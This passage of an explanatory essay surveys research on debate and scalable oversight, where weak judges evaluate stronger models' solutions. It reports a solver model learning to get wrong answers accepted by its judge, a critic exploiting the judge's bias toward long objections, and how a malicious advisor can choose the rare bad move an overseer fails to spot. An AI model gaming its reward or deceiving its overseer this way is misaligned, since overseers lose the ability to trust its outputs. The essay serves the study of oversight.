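A second advisor can be free to choose which side to argue. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and let a critic agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged the solution. In three of the five model combinations they tried, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution.

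In these three cases the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once it had a critic and took the critic's word instead, so it was simply trusting a second advisor.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, as Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which the strongest alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where the judge sees a separate case for each answer. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from hearing an independent opposing view, and the exchange that follows may add little.

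Training can teach a critic to deceive the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers accepted, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

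This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the criticism. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors.

In debate, one of the two experts always argues for the right answer, a protection that an agent may lack in practice. An agent with a single malicious advisor has no opposing expert to consult, and an agent with two malicious advisors could hear a debate between two wrong answers. The opponent also has to be about as capable as the liar, and even then a large gap between the experts and the judge is a problem. Elasky and colleagues report that Engels and co-authors (2025) tested four tasks for supervising a stronger system. Debate was the most successful, but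 success declined in all four tasks as the supervised system became stronger.

### Is judging advice easier than producing it?

People who hope to use a more capable advisor often rely on the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces one version of this claim to computer science. Someone who wants the two prime factors of a very large number may have to search for a long time, but if an advisor supplies them, they can be checked with a single multiplication, whatever the advisor's motives.

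There is some evidence that language models are also better at checking solutions than at writing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, the comparison favors checking, because a model that guesses will judge about half the steps correctly if right and wrong steps are equally common, whereas guessing hardly helps it write a proof. The errors were also accidental, not chosen to be hard to spot.

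Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from programming. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The factoring example comes from NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check, so checking is easy for those problems by definition.

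Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one when there are many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to locate. Similarly, a programmer may easily write one safe program and still struggle to tell whether somebody else's is safe. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says studies usually find checking easier, but cites one in which language models were better at writing statements of what a program should output than at telling which such statements were correct.

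Chess advice is hard to check because a move is good only if it works against every reply, and every reply leads to further choices. Two opposed experts can shorten the work. If one claims that a move wins and the other names the best reply, the player only needs to follow that line until it reaches a position they can judge. This works only if the experts are similarly skilled and the player has enough time. Max had little time and could not follow a line far enough for Conor's objections to help him.

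Even when an agent can usually check advice easily, a malicious advisor can look for the exceptions. Suppose a player recognises 99% of bad moves, and each position offers 30 of them. A random bad move would deceive the player one time in a hundred. But if the errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 30 looks good to the player, and an advisor who knows the player well can recommend that one. Over 40 such positions, the advisor is almost certain to get at least one chance. Testing the player on random bad moves would not reveal this vulnerability.

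An agent can respond by accepting only advice it can check, and asking for different advice when it can't. Miller and colleagues describe a task where this would work. The agent chooses the input to a mathematical function and receives the output as its reward. If the agent can calculate the output easily, a hostile advisor can only waste a little of its time. If it can calculate the output for only some inputs, a friendly advisor would probably look for the best input among those, and the agent would miss any better inputs that it can't check.

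If the player can only estimate the output, even a player who estimates well again has to know how likely the advisor is to be friendly or hostile. An input that looks good is probably even better than it looks if the advisor is friendly, and much worse if it is hostile. Judging the advice also helps only if the agent acts on its judgement, which Robinson and colleagues' language models often failed to do.
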